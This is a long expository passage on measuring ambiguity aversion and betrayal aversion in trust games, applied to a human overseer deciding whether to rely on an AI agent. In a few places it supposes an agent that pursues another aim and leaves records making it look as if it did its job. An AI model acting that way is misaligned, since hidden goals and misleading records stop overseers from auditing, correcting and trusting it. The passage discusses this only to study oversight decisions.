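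A single matching probability still reflects both a person's attitude to ambiguity and her beliefs. Suppose an overseer values a bet that her AI agent will behave as much as a lottery with a 50% chance of winning the same prize. She may think the agent has a 50% chance of behaving and be neutral about ambiguity, or she may think it has a 60% chance and dislike ambiguity. An experimenter using an urn can assume that she considers the colours equally likely, but can't make a similar assumption about her beliefs about an AI agent.

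Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, found a way to measure ambiguity attitudes in which people's beliefs cancel out. The experimenter divides the future into three events, exactly one of which will happen, and elicits a matching probability for each event and for each pair of events. A person who is neutral about ambiguity answers with her own probabilities. These add up to 1 for the single events and 2 for the pairs, because each event belongs to two pairs. Her answers therefore average 1/3 for single events and 2/3 for pairs, whatever she believes. Any departure from these averages reflects a person's attitude to ambiguity.

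Let *ms* be the average matching probability of the single events and *mc* the average for the pairs. The aversion index is

*b* = 1 − (*ms* + *mc*),

and the insensitivity index is

*a* = 3 × (1/3 − (*mc* − *ms*)).

Both *a* and *b* are 0 for a person who is neutral toward ambiguity. Someone so averse to ambiguity that she would trade an ambiguous bet for one with no chance of winning has a *b* of 1, and someone who seeks ambiguity has a negative *b*. Someone who finds a bet that wins on either of two events no more attractive than a bet on just one of them has an *a* of 1. The letters are the same as before because they measure the same features of the curve, but now relative to known odds.

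Measuring *b* alone takes only an event and its opposite, whose matching probabilities should add up to 1. Measuring insensitivity takes at least three events, so that single events can be compared with pairs. In *Belief hedges*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to other sets of events in which beliefs cancel out, and showed that the resulting indices are valid under all the popular theories of ambiguity.

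Baillon, Huang and their colleagues tested the indices by putting people under time pressure. Participants became less sensitive to differences in likelihood but not more averse to ambiguity, as one would expect if *a* reflects how well people tell likelihoods apart and *b* reflects how much they dislike not knowing the odds. The result also suggests that an overseer who has to approve an agent's actions quickly may get worse at telling safe actions from unsafe ones without becoming more cautious overall.

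### The overseer's six answers

For the database job, the three events could be that the agent stays within its task, deviates harmlessly, or pursues another aim. An experimenter offers the overseer a prize if a given event happens, and varies the odds of a lottery for the same prize until she is indifferent between the two offers. Suppose she gives these answers.

| The overseer wins if the agent ... | Matching probability |
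|---|---|
| stays within its task | 0.50 |
| deviates harmlessly | 0.22 |
| pursues another aim | 0.18 |
| stays within its task or deviates harmlessly | 0.68 |
| stays within its task or pursues another aim | 0.62 |
| deviates harmlessly or pursues another aim | 0.44 |

The single events average *ms* = 0.30 and the pairs average *mc* = 0.58. So *b* = 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 and *a* = 3 × (0.333 − 0.28) = 0.16.

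Her *b* of 0.12 means that she dislikes ambiguity somewhat. Her six answers average 0.44, where a neutral person's would average 0.50, so she gives up about six percentage points of winning chance per bet to have known odds. Pessimism alone does not raise *b*, because one of the bets pays if the agent pursues another aim. A pessimist would find that bet attractive, and her high answer there would offset her low answers elsewhere.

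An *a* of 0.16 means her answers move only 84% as much as her beliefs. If a new test raised her probability that the agent behaves by ten percentage points, the chance of winning she would require from a lottery to accept it instead of the agent would rise by 8.4 points.

The straight line with these indices is *m* = 0.02 + 0.84*p*, and we can also use it to estimate her beliefs. The probabilities that best fit her answers are about 0.54 for staying within the task, 0.26 for a harmless deviation and 0.20 for another aim. This line implies that she prefers to bet at known odds for any event she considers more than 12.5% likely, and on the agent for anything less likely.

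Her attitude matters little for the original job, in which the agent either does what she intended or does not. If she values money in proportion to its amount and does not distort known probabilities, she relies on the agent when 0.02 + 0.84*p* is at least 2/7, which raises her threshold from 0.29 to 0.32. To refuse an agent that she thinks 60% likely to behave, she would need a *b* above 0.43 even if she were completely insensitive. In the Dutch panel, only about one person in twenty was that averse to ambiguity about the stock market. Explaining the high cutoffs in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trust game by ambiguity therefore requires a different argument, based on the formula for rank-dependent utility.

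Her attitude matters much more when the stakes are high. If the bad result is worth 0, her attitude raises her threshold from 0.67 to 0.77. If it is worth −100, the neutral threshold is 0.96, but the line never rises above 0.86 for an uncertain event, so she will not rely on the agent unless she is sure of it. A fixed penalty for betrayal, by contrast, matters mostly in everyday jobs.

This result depends on whether a straight line describes how people treat failures they consider very unlikely. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, warn against extrapolating from moderately likely events to rare ones. In their experiment with very unlikely events, about a third of the participants were close to neutral, and the rest gave rare events too much weight. They also gave a rare event more weight on its own than as part of a larger event. An overseer who does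 this might worry more about one vividly described failure by the agent than about the same failure in a long list.

With stronger insensitivity, as in the Dutch estimates, an overseer's decision would depend mainly on the stakes and hardly at all on evidence about the agent. The median Dutch participant had an *a* of about 0.60 and a *b* of about 0.06, which gives *m* = 0.27 + 0.40*p*. If she felt the same about an AI agent, she would rely on it in the original job even if she thought it only 4% likely to behave. In the second job, where a bad result is worth 0, she would refuse unless she thought it at least 99% likely. A test that raised her probability from 0.20 to 0.71 would raise her weight only from 0.35 to 0.56, so she would go on checking in the second job, although the same evidence should persuade a neutral overseer to rely on the agent.

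The method is unlikely to work as smoothly on agents as it does on stock prices, because the experimenter must find out which event happened in order to pay out a bet. Anyone can look up a stock index, but an agent that pursued another aim may have left records that look as if it did its job. If the overseer suspects that the experimenter will miss some of these cases, her answers will reflect her view of the audit as well as her view of the agent.

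### The trust game at equal beliefs

Li, Turmunkh and Wakker applied the method to trust between people in 2019, the year before their study of betrayal aversion. They recruited 182 students in Rotterdam and used Bohnet and Zeckhauser's payoffs, but added a middle option for the trustee that gave him 18 and the trustor 10. This option created the third event that the method needs.

Each student began by drawing a sealed envelope containing the one decision that would count for payment, which gave her a reason to take each question seriously. She first decided whether to trust, then answered 24 questions, four for each single event or pair. In a typical question, she chose between winning €15 if her partner had chosen to share and winning €15 with a 50% chance. If she chose the partner, the next question offered a better lottery, and if she chose the lottery, the next offered a worse one.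 Finally, she decided what to do as a trustee. Li and colleagues dropped 20 students whose answers repeatedly broke basic logic, for example by valuing one event above a pair that included it.

Of the trustors, 54% trusted. Among trustees, 22% shared, 25% chose the middle option and 53% took the 22. More ambiguity-averse students trusted less often than other students with the same beliefs about their partners. Students whose *b* was one standard deviation (0.17) higher were about 8 percentage points less likely to trust. This estimate is about twice its standard error, so it is only just statistically significant by the usual standard.

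Beliefs mattered less to students who were more insensitive, though insensitivity had no clear effect of its own. Among students with an *a* of 0, a rise of one standard deviation in optimism about the partner raised the chance of trusting by 26 percentage points. The increase was 22 points at the median *a* of 0.16 and 15 points at 0.34. Insensitive students therefore trusted less than others if they were optimistic and more if they were pessimistic. This is the strongest evidence that the curve affects decisions to trust, because simple dislike of ambiguity would have lowered trust among both optimists and pessimists.

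On average, however, the students were not averse to ambiguity about their partners (the mean of *b* was −0.01 and the median was 0). Ambiguity aversion can help explain why one student trusted and another with the same beliefs did not, but it cannot explain any reluctance among the students as a group in this sample. Li and colleagues note that many recent studies have also found less ambiguity aversion than economists once expected.

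The order of the tasks also leaves some doubt, because students answered the 24 questions after deciding whether to trust, and some may have adjusted their answers to fit that decision. A student who dreads betrayal might also dislike any bet on her partner, which would both raise her *b* and lower her trust. The three treatments in the 2020 experiment were designed to separate these motives.

Li and colleagues also asked the standard survey questions about trust, such as whether most people can be trusted. Students with more optimistic beliefs about their partners gave more trusting answers, but the answers were not significantly related to ambiguity attitudes. If the same holds for AI, two overseers could report equal trust in an agent, yet only one might let it work alone because of a difference in ambiguity attitudes that the survey didn't measure.

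### Stable people and different sources

The findings of von Gaudecker and colleagues suggest that an overseer's attitudes to ambiguity about stocks or urns may help predict how she treats an AI agent, though they should be a poor guide if aversion depends on the source. The researchers measured attitudes to ambiguity about the stock index in six waves between November 2018 and May 2021, and in one wave they also asked about the coming winter's temperatures in the Netherlands, to see whether people who were more averse than others on one occasion were also more averse on another.

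Attitudes toward stock-market ambiguity appear stable over time after a correction for measurement error, which uses one wave to check another. With the correction, the relation between the first three waves and the last three was almost 1 for both aversion and insensitivity. In the raw answers, the correlation was about 0.25 for aversion and 0.36 for insensitivity. Those answers were noisy, and in a typical wave 55% of participants made at least one choice implying that they valued an event more than a larger event containing it.

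After the same correction, differences between people in ambiguity aversion carry over from one source to another more fully than differences in insensitivity. The slope from stocks to temperature was about 1 for aversion and about 0.6 for insensitivity. A slope of 1 means that someone who was more averse than another person about stocks was, on average, more averse about temperature by the same amount. Von Gaudecker and colleagues conclude that ambiguity aversion is a stable preference, while people perceive different amounts of ambiguity in different fields.

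People also differed widely. The researchers sorted them into four types: 30% were nearly neutral toward ambiguity, 27% were averse to it, 23% sought it, and 20% chose so erratically that the researchers could infer little from their choices. The answers also predicted decisions outside the experiment. Averse people were 23 percentage points less likely than nearly neutral ones to own risky assets, and still 8 points less likely after controlling for wealth, education, risk aversion and other characteristics.

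These results weaken the claim that a person's attitudes to different sources are unrelated. They are consistent with a more modest claim, that each person has a general level of aversion, which some sources raise or lower for most people. The experiment with the French students supports this. Students who were more pessimistic about known probabilities were also more pessimistic about stocks and temperatures, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.86, but the group as a whole was more pessimistic about these unknown sources than about known probabilities. An overseer's answers about stocks might therefore show whether she will be more cautious than her colleagues with an AI agent, but not how cautious the group will be overall.

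Stocks and temperatures are also a narrow test, because neither has an aim that could conflict with the person's own, and Dutch adults have years of experience with both. Measurements of attitudes to machine forecasts are more relevant to AI, though a forecast does not act on anybody's behalf.

An AI agent might not count as a single source. Abdellaoui and colleagues require that a person treat equally likely events within a source alike. An overseer may know from experience how often software fails for lack of ability, but have no comparable experience of agents that pursue a different aim. Even if she thinks lack of ability and a different aim each have a 10% chance of ruining the job, she may pay more to avoid the different aim. Describing her attitudes would then take one curve for the agent's competence and another for its aims, and her attitude to the agent would depend on which kind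 of failure she had in mind.

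## How rank-dependent utility can reproduce the trust-game result

Li and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that ambiguity can explain why American trustors asked for 0.54 on average, even though moderate ambiguity aversion raises an overseer's threshold only from 0.29 to about 0.32. A trustor who names a minimum acceptable probability (MAP) is choosing a rule that sets her decision for every possible proportion of trustees who shared, rather than deciding about a single gamble. If she judges the rule as a whole, her attitude to ambiguity and her beliefs about strangers can both affect her MAP. In their example, a trustor who does not mind betrayal still demands better odds from a person than from a bowl of marbles.

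### Two decision trees

Bohnet and colleagues argue that ambiguity cannot affect a MAP. Their argument corresponds to a tree in which the first fork settles *p*\*, the proportion of trustees who shared. The fork has 101 branches, one for each value from 0.00 to 1.00. On each branch, the trustor sees the value and chooses between the safe 10 and a gamble with those known odds. Her MAP is the value at which she switches to the gamble. She faces no ambiguity on any branch, so only her attitude to risk affects her MAP.

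In the tree that Li and colleagues prefer, the trustor first writes down her MAP. All the uncertainty comes afterwards: what *p*\* is, whether it reaches her MAP, and what her partner chose. She ends up with 15, 10 or 8, and the chance of each depends on her MAP. She isn't told these chances, so the whole choice is ambiguous.

The two trees lead to the same answer if she isolates, that is, if she judges each branch as if the other branches did not exist. An expected utility maximiser can isolate without changing her choices. By the end of the 1980s, decision theorists understood that anyone who isolates, sticks to her plans and multiplies out the probabilities of successive draws must obey expected utility. A person who dislikes ambiguity does not obey it, so she must violate at least one of these principles, but the theory doesn't determine which. In Li and colleagues' example, she still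 multiplies out the probabilities but does not isolate.

They give two reasons to expect this of real trustors. First, participants learn *p*\* only after handing in their MAP, so they experience the events in the order of the second tree. Second, three outcomes are easier to think about than 101 separate decisions. Both reasons are plausible, but neither is evidence of what participants actually did.

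### Do people isolate?

In *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) tested isolation with two bags of poker chips. One bag held a red and a blue chip, and the other held two chips of unknown colours. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown bag, so anyone who chose the known bag accepted a slightly smaller prize to avoid ambiguity. When participants picked a colour and made only one choice between the bags, 50% chose the known bag.

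Other participants chose a bag for red and a bag for blue, and a die decided which of the two choices would count. Someone who isolates and dislikes ambiguity should choose the known bag both times. Someone who considers both choices together can see that choosing the unknown bag both times gives her an even chance of winning €10.20 whatever chips are in it, because the die is equally likely to pick either colour. Only 29% chose the known bag twice when a randomly selected participant rolled the die beforehand, and 25% when that participant rolled it after drawing the chips. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants isolated and about half combined their choices.

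A follow-up with 215 people found a smaller effect. The share who revealed ambiguity aversion fell by 11 percentage points when there were two choices, a drop that was significant only at the 10% level. It implies that roughly a quarter of ambiguity-averse people combined the two choices. The trust game also differs from this experiment because *p*\* is unknown, while a die has known odds. The results make it likely that some trustors did not isolate, but we can't tell from them how many.

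They also create a problem for matching probabilities, the method that Li and colleagues prefer to MAPs. The experimenter asks many questions and pays for only one, so an averse person who considers the questions together may look neutral. The sealed envelopes in the Rotterdam trust experiments may not prevent this, because rolling the die beforehand did not get people to treat each question separately in the experiment with the bags.

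Li and colleagues also discuss a 2016 replication by Quercia, which inferred MAPs from lists of choices, expressed probabilities as frequencies and improved the instructions. Participants understood the procedure better, and the results still matched the original. A list puts each possible *p*\* on its own line, which should encourage people to consider each one in isolation, so the result counts somewhat against the ambiguity explanation. Li and colleagues reply that these changes do not remove the problem, and a participant can indeed still judge a list as a whole.

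### Weights that depend on rank

To show what a trustor who does not isolate might write, Li and colleagues use rank-dependent utility, in the form that David Schmeidler published in 1989. In this model an outcome's weight depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be a person's own probabilities for the best, middle and worst outcomes, and let *w* be her source function, the curve that turns beliefs into weights. Then

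- the best outcome has weight *w*(*p*₁),
- the middle outcome has weight *w*(*p*₁ + *p*₂) − *w*(*p*₁),
- the worst outcome has weight 1 − *w*(*p*₁ + *p*₂).

She multiplies each outcome's utility by its weight and adds the results. *w*(*p*₁ + *p*₂) is the weight she gives to avoiding the worst outcome, and subtracting the best outcome's weight from it gives the middle outcome's weight. If *w*(*p*) = *p*, the weights are just the probabilities and she maximises expected utility. If *w*(*p*) = *p*², three outcomes she considers equally likely have weights of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, from best to worst, so she acts as if the worst were five times as likely as the best.

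For the curve, Li and colleagues use a function that Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998:

*w*(*p*) = (exp(−(−ln *p*)^*α*))^*β*.

The parameter *β* controls aversion. When *α* is 1, the function reduces to *p*^*β*, so an even chance has a weight of 0.25 if *β* is 2 (ambiguity aversion), 0.50 if *β* is 1 (neutrality) and 0.71 if *β* is 1/2 (ambiguity seeking). The parameter *α* controls insensitivity. Values below 1 flatten the middle of the curve and steepen its ends. With *α* = 0.65 and *β* = 1.0467, for example, chances of 5%, 50% and 95% have weights of about 0.12, 0.44 and 0.86.

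### A trustor who does not mind betrayal

In the example, the trustor's utility is 1 for getting 15, 0.245 for getting 10 and 0 for getting 8, and she does not care whether a person or a marble causes the bad outcome. She does not overweight or underweight known probabilities. If she evaluated each gamble in isolation, she would accept any with a known probability of getting 15 above 0.245, and she would write 0.25, the next whole percentage point.

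Li and colleagues also specify her beliefs about *p*\*. They suppose she estimates from past experience with strangers that 29% share. She thinks there is an even chance that this figure is right, and if it is wrong, she considers all 101 values of *p*\* equally likely.

If she writes 0.25, she gets the safe 10 whenever *p*\* is below 0.25, which has a probability of 0.124. Adding up her chances over the higher values of *p*\* gives a 0.380 probability of getting 15 and a 0.496 probability of getting 8. If she writes 0.73, she almost always gets the safe 10. The table shows the calculations for both answers for an ambiguity-averse trustor with *α* = 1 and *β* = 2, whose curve is *w*(*p*) = *p*².

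| Outcome | Utility | Probability, MAP 0.25 | Weight, MAP 0.25 | Probability, MAP 0.73 | Weight, MAP 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 0.380 | 0.145 | 0.120 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.124 | 0.109 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.746 | 0.019 | 0.037 |
| Value to her | | | 0.171 | | 0.247 |

For MAP 0.25, the weight of the best outcome is 0.380², or 0.145. The weight of the middle outcome is (0.380 + 0.124)² − 0.380², or 0.109. The value of this answer is therefore 0.145 + 0.109 × 0.245, or 0.171. The same steps give a value of 0.247 for MAP 0.73, her best answer. A neutral person with the same beliefs and utilities would value MAP 0.25 at 0.410 and MAP 0.73 at 0.331, and would choose 0.25.

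The averse trustor has little reason to write exactly 0.73, though. Any answer from 0.60 to 1 is worth between 0.245 and 0.247 to her, and the safe 10 alone is worth 0.245, so the gamble adds almost nothing. The most common answer in the American trust game was 0.75, which is close to 0.73, but someone with this curve could have written almost any high number and been nearly as well off.

### How beliefs enter the cutoff

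A little calculus shows where Bohnet and colleagues' argument stops working. Let *s* be the utility of the safe payoff, *G* the trustor's overall probability of getting 15, and *N* her overall probability of not getting 8. The value of her MAP is then

(1 − *s*) · *w*(*G*) + *s* · *w*(*N*).

Suppose she considers raising her MAP just past some value *p*. If *p*\* turns out to be *p*, she will now get the safe 10 instead of the gamble. This lowers *G* in proportion to *p* and raises *N* in proportion to 1 − *p*. She stops raising her MAP when the loss and the gain balance, which happens when

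*p*/(1 − *p*) = [*s*/(1 − *s*)] · [*w*′(*N*)/*w*′(*G*)],

where *w*′ is the slope of her curve. If the curve is a straight line, the two slopes are equal and the best cutoff is *s*, whatever she believes about strangers. This is Bohnet and colleagues' result. If the curve bends, the slopes usually differ, and her beliefs affect the cutoff because they determine *G* and *N*.

With *w*(*p*) = *p*², the ratio of the slopes is *N*/*G*. In the trust game at a MAP of 0.73, *N* is 0.981 and *G* is 0.120, so the ratio is about 8.2. Multiplying by 0.245/0.755 gives odds of about 2.65, which correspond to a probability just under 0.73. *G* is small because the trustor is pessimistic about strangers, and because she is ambiguity averse, this pessimism leads her to demand better odds.

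The same could happen to an overseer who decides in advance what audit pass rate would persuade her to let an agent work alone. If she dislikes ambiguity and expects agents to do badly, she might set a stricter cutoff than she would apply if she already knew the pass rate.

### Other attitudes and the size of the gap

In the chance version, the risky dictator game, Li and colleagues assume that a participant considers all 101 values of *p*\* equally likely. They keep her curve the same in both games and compute her best MAP for each of five curves.

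| Attitude to ambiguity | *α* | *β* | MAP, trust game | MAP, chance version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Neutral (expected utility) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Seeking | 1 | 1/2 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Insensitive and slightly averse | 0.65 | 1.0467 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Extremely insensitive and averse | 0.30 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The averse trustor produces a gap of 34 points, more than the 22 points between the actual American groups. But few people are that averse. For three equally likely events, her curve implies an aversion index *b* of 0.44, which only about one in twenty members of the Dutch panel reached.

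The fourth row uses the parameters that researchers most often find for known probabilities, so they are only a stand-in for attitudes to ambiguity, as Li and colleagues point out. They produce a gap of 9 points, which is less than half the American gap and a little over half the 15-point gap in the six countries together. If half of the participants isolated and wrote 0.25 in both games, the average gap would shrink to between 4 and 5 points.

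The gap disappears in the last row because an extremely insensitive trustor writes 1.00 in both games. She treats anything short of certainty as far from certain, so she takes the safe payoff unless every trustee shared.

We can also use measured attitudes in the example. For three equally likely events, a Prelec curve with *α* = 0.38 and *β* = 0.88 has about the same *a* and *b* as the median member of the Dutch panel had for the stock market. This curve gives best MAPs of about 0.53 in the trust game and 0.35 in the chance version, close to the 0.54 and 0.32 that Americans wrote. But the gap disappears with a curve based on the median indices from the 2019 trust experiment in Rotterdam, which measured attitudes to a partner's choice. The MAPs are then 0.25 and 0.27. Ambiguity attitudes can therefore explain the American result if people are as insensitive to likelihood with strangers as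 the Dutch panel was with stocks, but not if they resemble the Rotterdam students.

### The beliefs the example needs

The example's result depends on the different beliefs in the two games as much as on the curve. The trustor expects about 40% of strangers to share, while the participant in the chance version expects a 50% probability. If they had the same beliefs, they would state the same MAP, because the example gives them the same utilities and curve. If their beliefs were swapped, the MAP would be higher in the chance version.

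Li and colleagues had no data on what the original participants believed, but their assumption is reasonable because people have some experience with strangers and none with the experimenters' envelope. Bohnet and colleagues mention the opposite possibility in a footnote. Participants might suspect that mean experimenters had put a low number in the envelope, which would make them more pessimistic in the chance version. Ambiguity-averse participants would then write a higher MAP in that version, which would hide some of the betrayal aversion.

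In *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability*, Polipciuc and Strobel (2023) changed the prospects people faced to check whether beliefs affect MAPs. When they registered the experiment in 2021, they wrote that any effect of the distribution of winning probabilities would be evidence that earlier estimates of betrayal aversion partly reflect something else. They found an effect, which contradicts Bohnet and colleagues' claim that beliefs are irrelevant. But people wrote lower MAPs when their prospects were worse, whereas Li and colleagues' averse trustor writes a higher one.

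If trustors behave like Polipciuc and Strobel's participants and expect little of strangers, their pessimism should have lowered their MAPs in the trust game, so the original experiments would have underestimated betrayal aversion. However, Polipciuc and Strobel gave each participant several distributions, so some may have anchored on the first. The result still counts against the combination of beliefs and attitudes in the example, but it supports the general point that a MAP can depend on more than preferences about outcomes.

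The example shows only that ambiguity could have produced the gap, and Li and colleagues claim no more than that. They conclude that MAPs reflect too many influences to support a clear inference about any one of them.

### Two explanations or two notations

Li and colleagues keep the same curve in both games, so their trustor has no special attitude to people and their example is an alternative to betrayal aversion. But source functions can also explain the gap by giving a person a more pessimistic curve for strangers' choices than for marbles. *Source Theory* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory with a separate weighting function for each source. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a lower weight for trust could count as another way to model betrayal aversion.

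A loss of utility from betrayal and a change in probability weighting can describe a single pair of MAPs equally well, so no analysis of that pair alone can show which description is right. For the American averages, Bohnet and colleagues' formula implies that a betrayal lowers utility by 0.48 units. The same averages also fit if utility is unchanged and a 0.54 chance that a stranger shares has a weight of only 0.32, as it does under a power curve with *β* = 1.85.

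Rank-dependent weights and betrayal aversion predict different choices if the safe payoff is lowered from 10 to 8, the amount a betrayed trustor receives. With rank-dependent weights alone, she should trust whenever the chance of sharing is above zero, since she can't end up with less money than the safe option gives her. This holds for every weighting curve and every such belief, whether or not she isolates. If betrayal has a cost of 0.48, she should still refuse unless the chance of sharing is at least 0.48/1.48, or 0.32, because being betrayed and getting 8 is worse for her than getting 8 safely. A refusal would therefore rule out an explanation based on weights alone, but it would not prove betrayal aversion, because a dislike of giving up control would also make her refuse.

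An experimenter can try to vary a pessimistic curve and a betrayal cost separately, because the curve depends on the source of uncertainty and the betrayal cost depends on the outcome. *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored* (Li, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) compared dependence on the source with dependence on the outcome, using several sources and several kinds of outcome, alone and in combination. In a trust game, the experimenter could offer the trustor a side bet on her partner's choice. A pessimistic curve should make her dislike this bet too, even though losing it would not mean that he had betrayed her trust.

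Probability weights are harder to apply to Aimone and Houser's experiment, which hid the partner's decision. Trustors gambled more often when a computer's draw with the same odds replaced that decision. The example with one curve and different beliefs cannot explain this difference, because trustors have no reason to change their beliefs about the strangers in the room when the method of payment changes. Source functions can accommodate it if the two methods count as separate sources with separate curves. But the methods differ mainly in whether the trustor will learn that her partner betrayed her, and a curve that changes with this difference would describe betrayal aversion rather than provide an alternative to it.

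## Does betrayal aversion survive when ambiguity is controlled for?

A person who gives strangers' choices too little weight should also dislike side bets on those choices, and Li and colleagues based their 2020 experiment on such bets. The students in it disliked betting on a possible betrayer no more than betting on someone's choice of snack, and Li and colleagues reported finding no betrayal aversion. Some other experimenters have found it, and others have not.

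### A card, a snack and a trustee

Li and colleagues randomly divided 248 students in Rotterdam into three groups. In the first, 88 students each drew a card from a deck of four. Each card carried the letter A, B or C, but the students did not know how many carried each letter, and they saw their own card's letter only at the end. In the second, 80 students each had an anonymous partner who chose one of three snacks. In the third, 80 students each had a partner who chose between sharing, a middle option and taking the 22, as in the 2019 trust experiment. These last 80 are among the 182 students in that experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence that students are comfortable betting on trustees.

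Everyone then answered the same kind of matching-probability questions as in 2019. Li and colleagues used the answers to compute the indices for ambiguity aversion (*b*) and insensitivity (*a*).

Picking a snack can't betray anyone, so comparing the card with the snack choice shows the effect of having a person decide the outcome. Comparing the snack choice with the trust game shows the effect of tempting that person to betray. Li and colleagues call uncertainty about another person's choice "social ambiguity", whether or not the choice can do harm.

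| Source of the uncertainty | Students | Mean *b* | Median *b* | Mean *a* | Median *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked card | 88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Partner's snack | 80 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Partner's choice in the trust game | 80 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

If the chance of betrayal made people dislike betting on a partner's choice, *b* should be highest in the bottom row, but it is lowest there. Students were significantly more averse to the card than to either kind of human choice. They were slightly less averse to the trustee than to the snack, but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.16). With 80 students in each of these two groups, a rise in *b* of about 0.08 would very likely have shown up if the index varied as much between students as it did in 2019.

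Insensitivity, by contrast, was about the same for the card and the snack but significantly higher for the trustee. In the *Online Appendix of “Social and Strategic Ambiguity versus Betrayal Aversion”*, Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) repeat the analysis without the students who had contradicted themselves at least twice. Insensitivity was still higher for the trustee than for the snack (*p* = 0.04), but the difference between the trustee and the card became only marginally significant (*p* = 0.06).

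### Harder to judge, but not more disliked

Li and colleagues interpret one index as reflecting how people feel about uncertainty and the other as reflecting how well they understand it. People did not mind uncertainty about a trustee, but they were worse at telling the trustee's likely choices from unlikely ones. To explain the lack of aversion, Li and colleagues cite Heath and Tversky's finding that people like to bet on subjects they know about. Students have some idea of what other students do with money or chocolate, but no idea what is in the deck.

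The insensitivity fits an older result by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, which Li and colleagues cite. Players in the older study made reasonable predictions about their opponents when asked, but they made little use of these predictions and acted as if their opponents chose at random.

Li and colleagues infer that people prefer to bet on the trustee when a win is unlikely and on the card when a win is likely. The inference depends on whether we use medians or means. The medians in the table give the lines *m* = 0.05 + 0.90*p* for the card and *m* = 0.145 + 0.72*p* for the trustee, which cross at a probability of 0.53. The means give *m* = 0.065 + 0.80*p* for the card and *m* = 0.165 + 0.72*p* for the trustee, which make the trustee the better bet at every probability.

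Even on the median lines, the extra insensitivity does not make a trustor reluctant at the usual payoffs of 15, 10 and 8. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she needs to think the trustee is 20% likely to share before she trusts, compared with 26% for a win before she gambles on the card. The trustee requires the higher probability only when the bad outcome is much worse. If that outcome is worth 0 instead of 8, she needs 72% for the trustee and 69% for the card.

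This makes it harder to explain the gap between the original trust game and the chance version by ambiguity. Li and colleagues' rank-dependent example failed to produce that gap with the median indices from 2019. It still fails with the new medians for the trustee and the card, which give best minimum acceptable probabilities (MAPs) of about 0.25 and 0.26. Social ambiguity can explain Li and colleagues' empirical findings, as they write, but they found a mild preference for people over cards, while the MAP experiments found the opposite. The Rotterdam students never stated a MAP, so they might not have shown the gap found in the American experiments.

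### Whether a bet exposes anyone to betrayal

A student in the third group could win €15 if her partner shared, but in another question she could win €15 if he took the 22. So the experiment may have measured how she feels about predicting a selfish act rather than suffering one.

A simple calculation shows how much the hurt of betrayal would change *a* and *b*. Suppose that losing a bet because the partner took the 22 hurts as much as losing a further fraction *k* of the prize. This hurt affects three of the six bets, those on sharing, on the middle option and on either of the two. If the partner takes the 22 with probability *P*, each of these three matching probabilities falls by *kP*. The formulas then give a rise of *kP* in *b* and an equal fall in *a*. The American MAPs implied that a betrayal hurts by roughly the equivalent of €3 on a €15 bet. If half of the partners take the 22, a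 hurt of that size would raise *b* by 0.10. In fact, *b* was 0.06 lower for the trustee than for the snack, and *a* was higher.

So the experiment should have detected the hurt if losing a bet on a partner's kindness felt like a betrayal and nothing offset that feeling. But a student who bets on selfishness and wins may enjoy having seen through her partner, which would raise the other three matching probabilities. If she enjoys that as much as she minds losing a bet on kindness, *b* does not change.

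A more basic reason to doubt that the bets hurt in this way is that the prize comes from the experimenters, and the partner's decision was about how to divide other money. When he takes the 22, he does not break any trust that the student showed by betting. She could therefore dread betrayal intensely and still be happy to bet on what he will do.

The sealed envelope that each student drew at the start supports Li and colleagues here. It could contain the trust game itself, in either role, so each student was thinking about a partner who might really betray her. But the more the envelope led students to treat each question separately, the less any dread of the trust game would have carried over to the bets.

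The experiment is therefore evidence against one of the two accounts from the rank-dependent model, in which people have a more pessimistic curve for strangers than for chance devices. Such a curve would have shown up in the bets, but a loss of utility from betrayal might not have, so the experiment leaves that version of betrayal aversion largely untested. Li and colleagues say that they make no strong empirical claims at this early stage. They also suggest that betrayal may hurt, but that the pleasure of having one's trust honoured may cancel the pain.

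The trust decisions in the larger 2019 sample give a rough check on this. Trustees betrayed 53% of the time, which made trusting worth 10.04 points on average, against a safe 10. A little over half of the students trusted, about what we would expect if they held roughly correct beliefs and cared only about money. If each betrayal had also felt like losing another 3 points, trusting would have been worth only 8.45, and most of those who trusted would have needed to be much more optimistic about their partners. Generosity could have offset some of that loss, though, because trusting always left the partner better off.

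### When people know the odds

Another way to remove ambiguity is to tell people the odds. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, did this with students at Cornell University. A trustor could keep $5 or hand it to a trustee, who then received $20 and either returned $10 or kept everything. The experimenters first collected the decisions of 77 trustees and sorted almost all of them into two groups, one in which 80% had returned the money and one in which 46% had. They then truthfully told each trustor her chance of having a trustworthy partner, and also offered her a lottery with the same odds, in which she could stake her $5 to win $10.

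| Chance of getting $10 | Trustors | Trusted the partner | Took the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 70.0% | 77.5% |
| 46% | 35 | 54.3% | 28.6% |

At 80% odds, the shares of people who trusted and who gambled did not differ significantly. At 46%, nearly twice as many people trusted as gambled, although trusting returned an average of $4.60 for the $5 they gave up. Raising the odds from 46% to 80% increased the share who took the lottery by 49 percentage points, but the share who trusted by only 16. People thus responded weakly to the odds when another person was involved, as in Li and colleagues' third group. The Cornell participants knew the odds, so missing information cannot fully explain their weak response.

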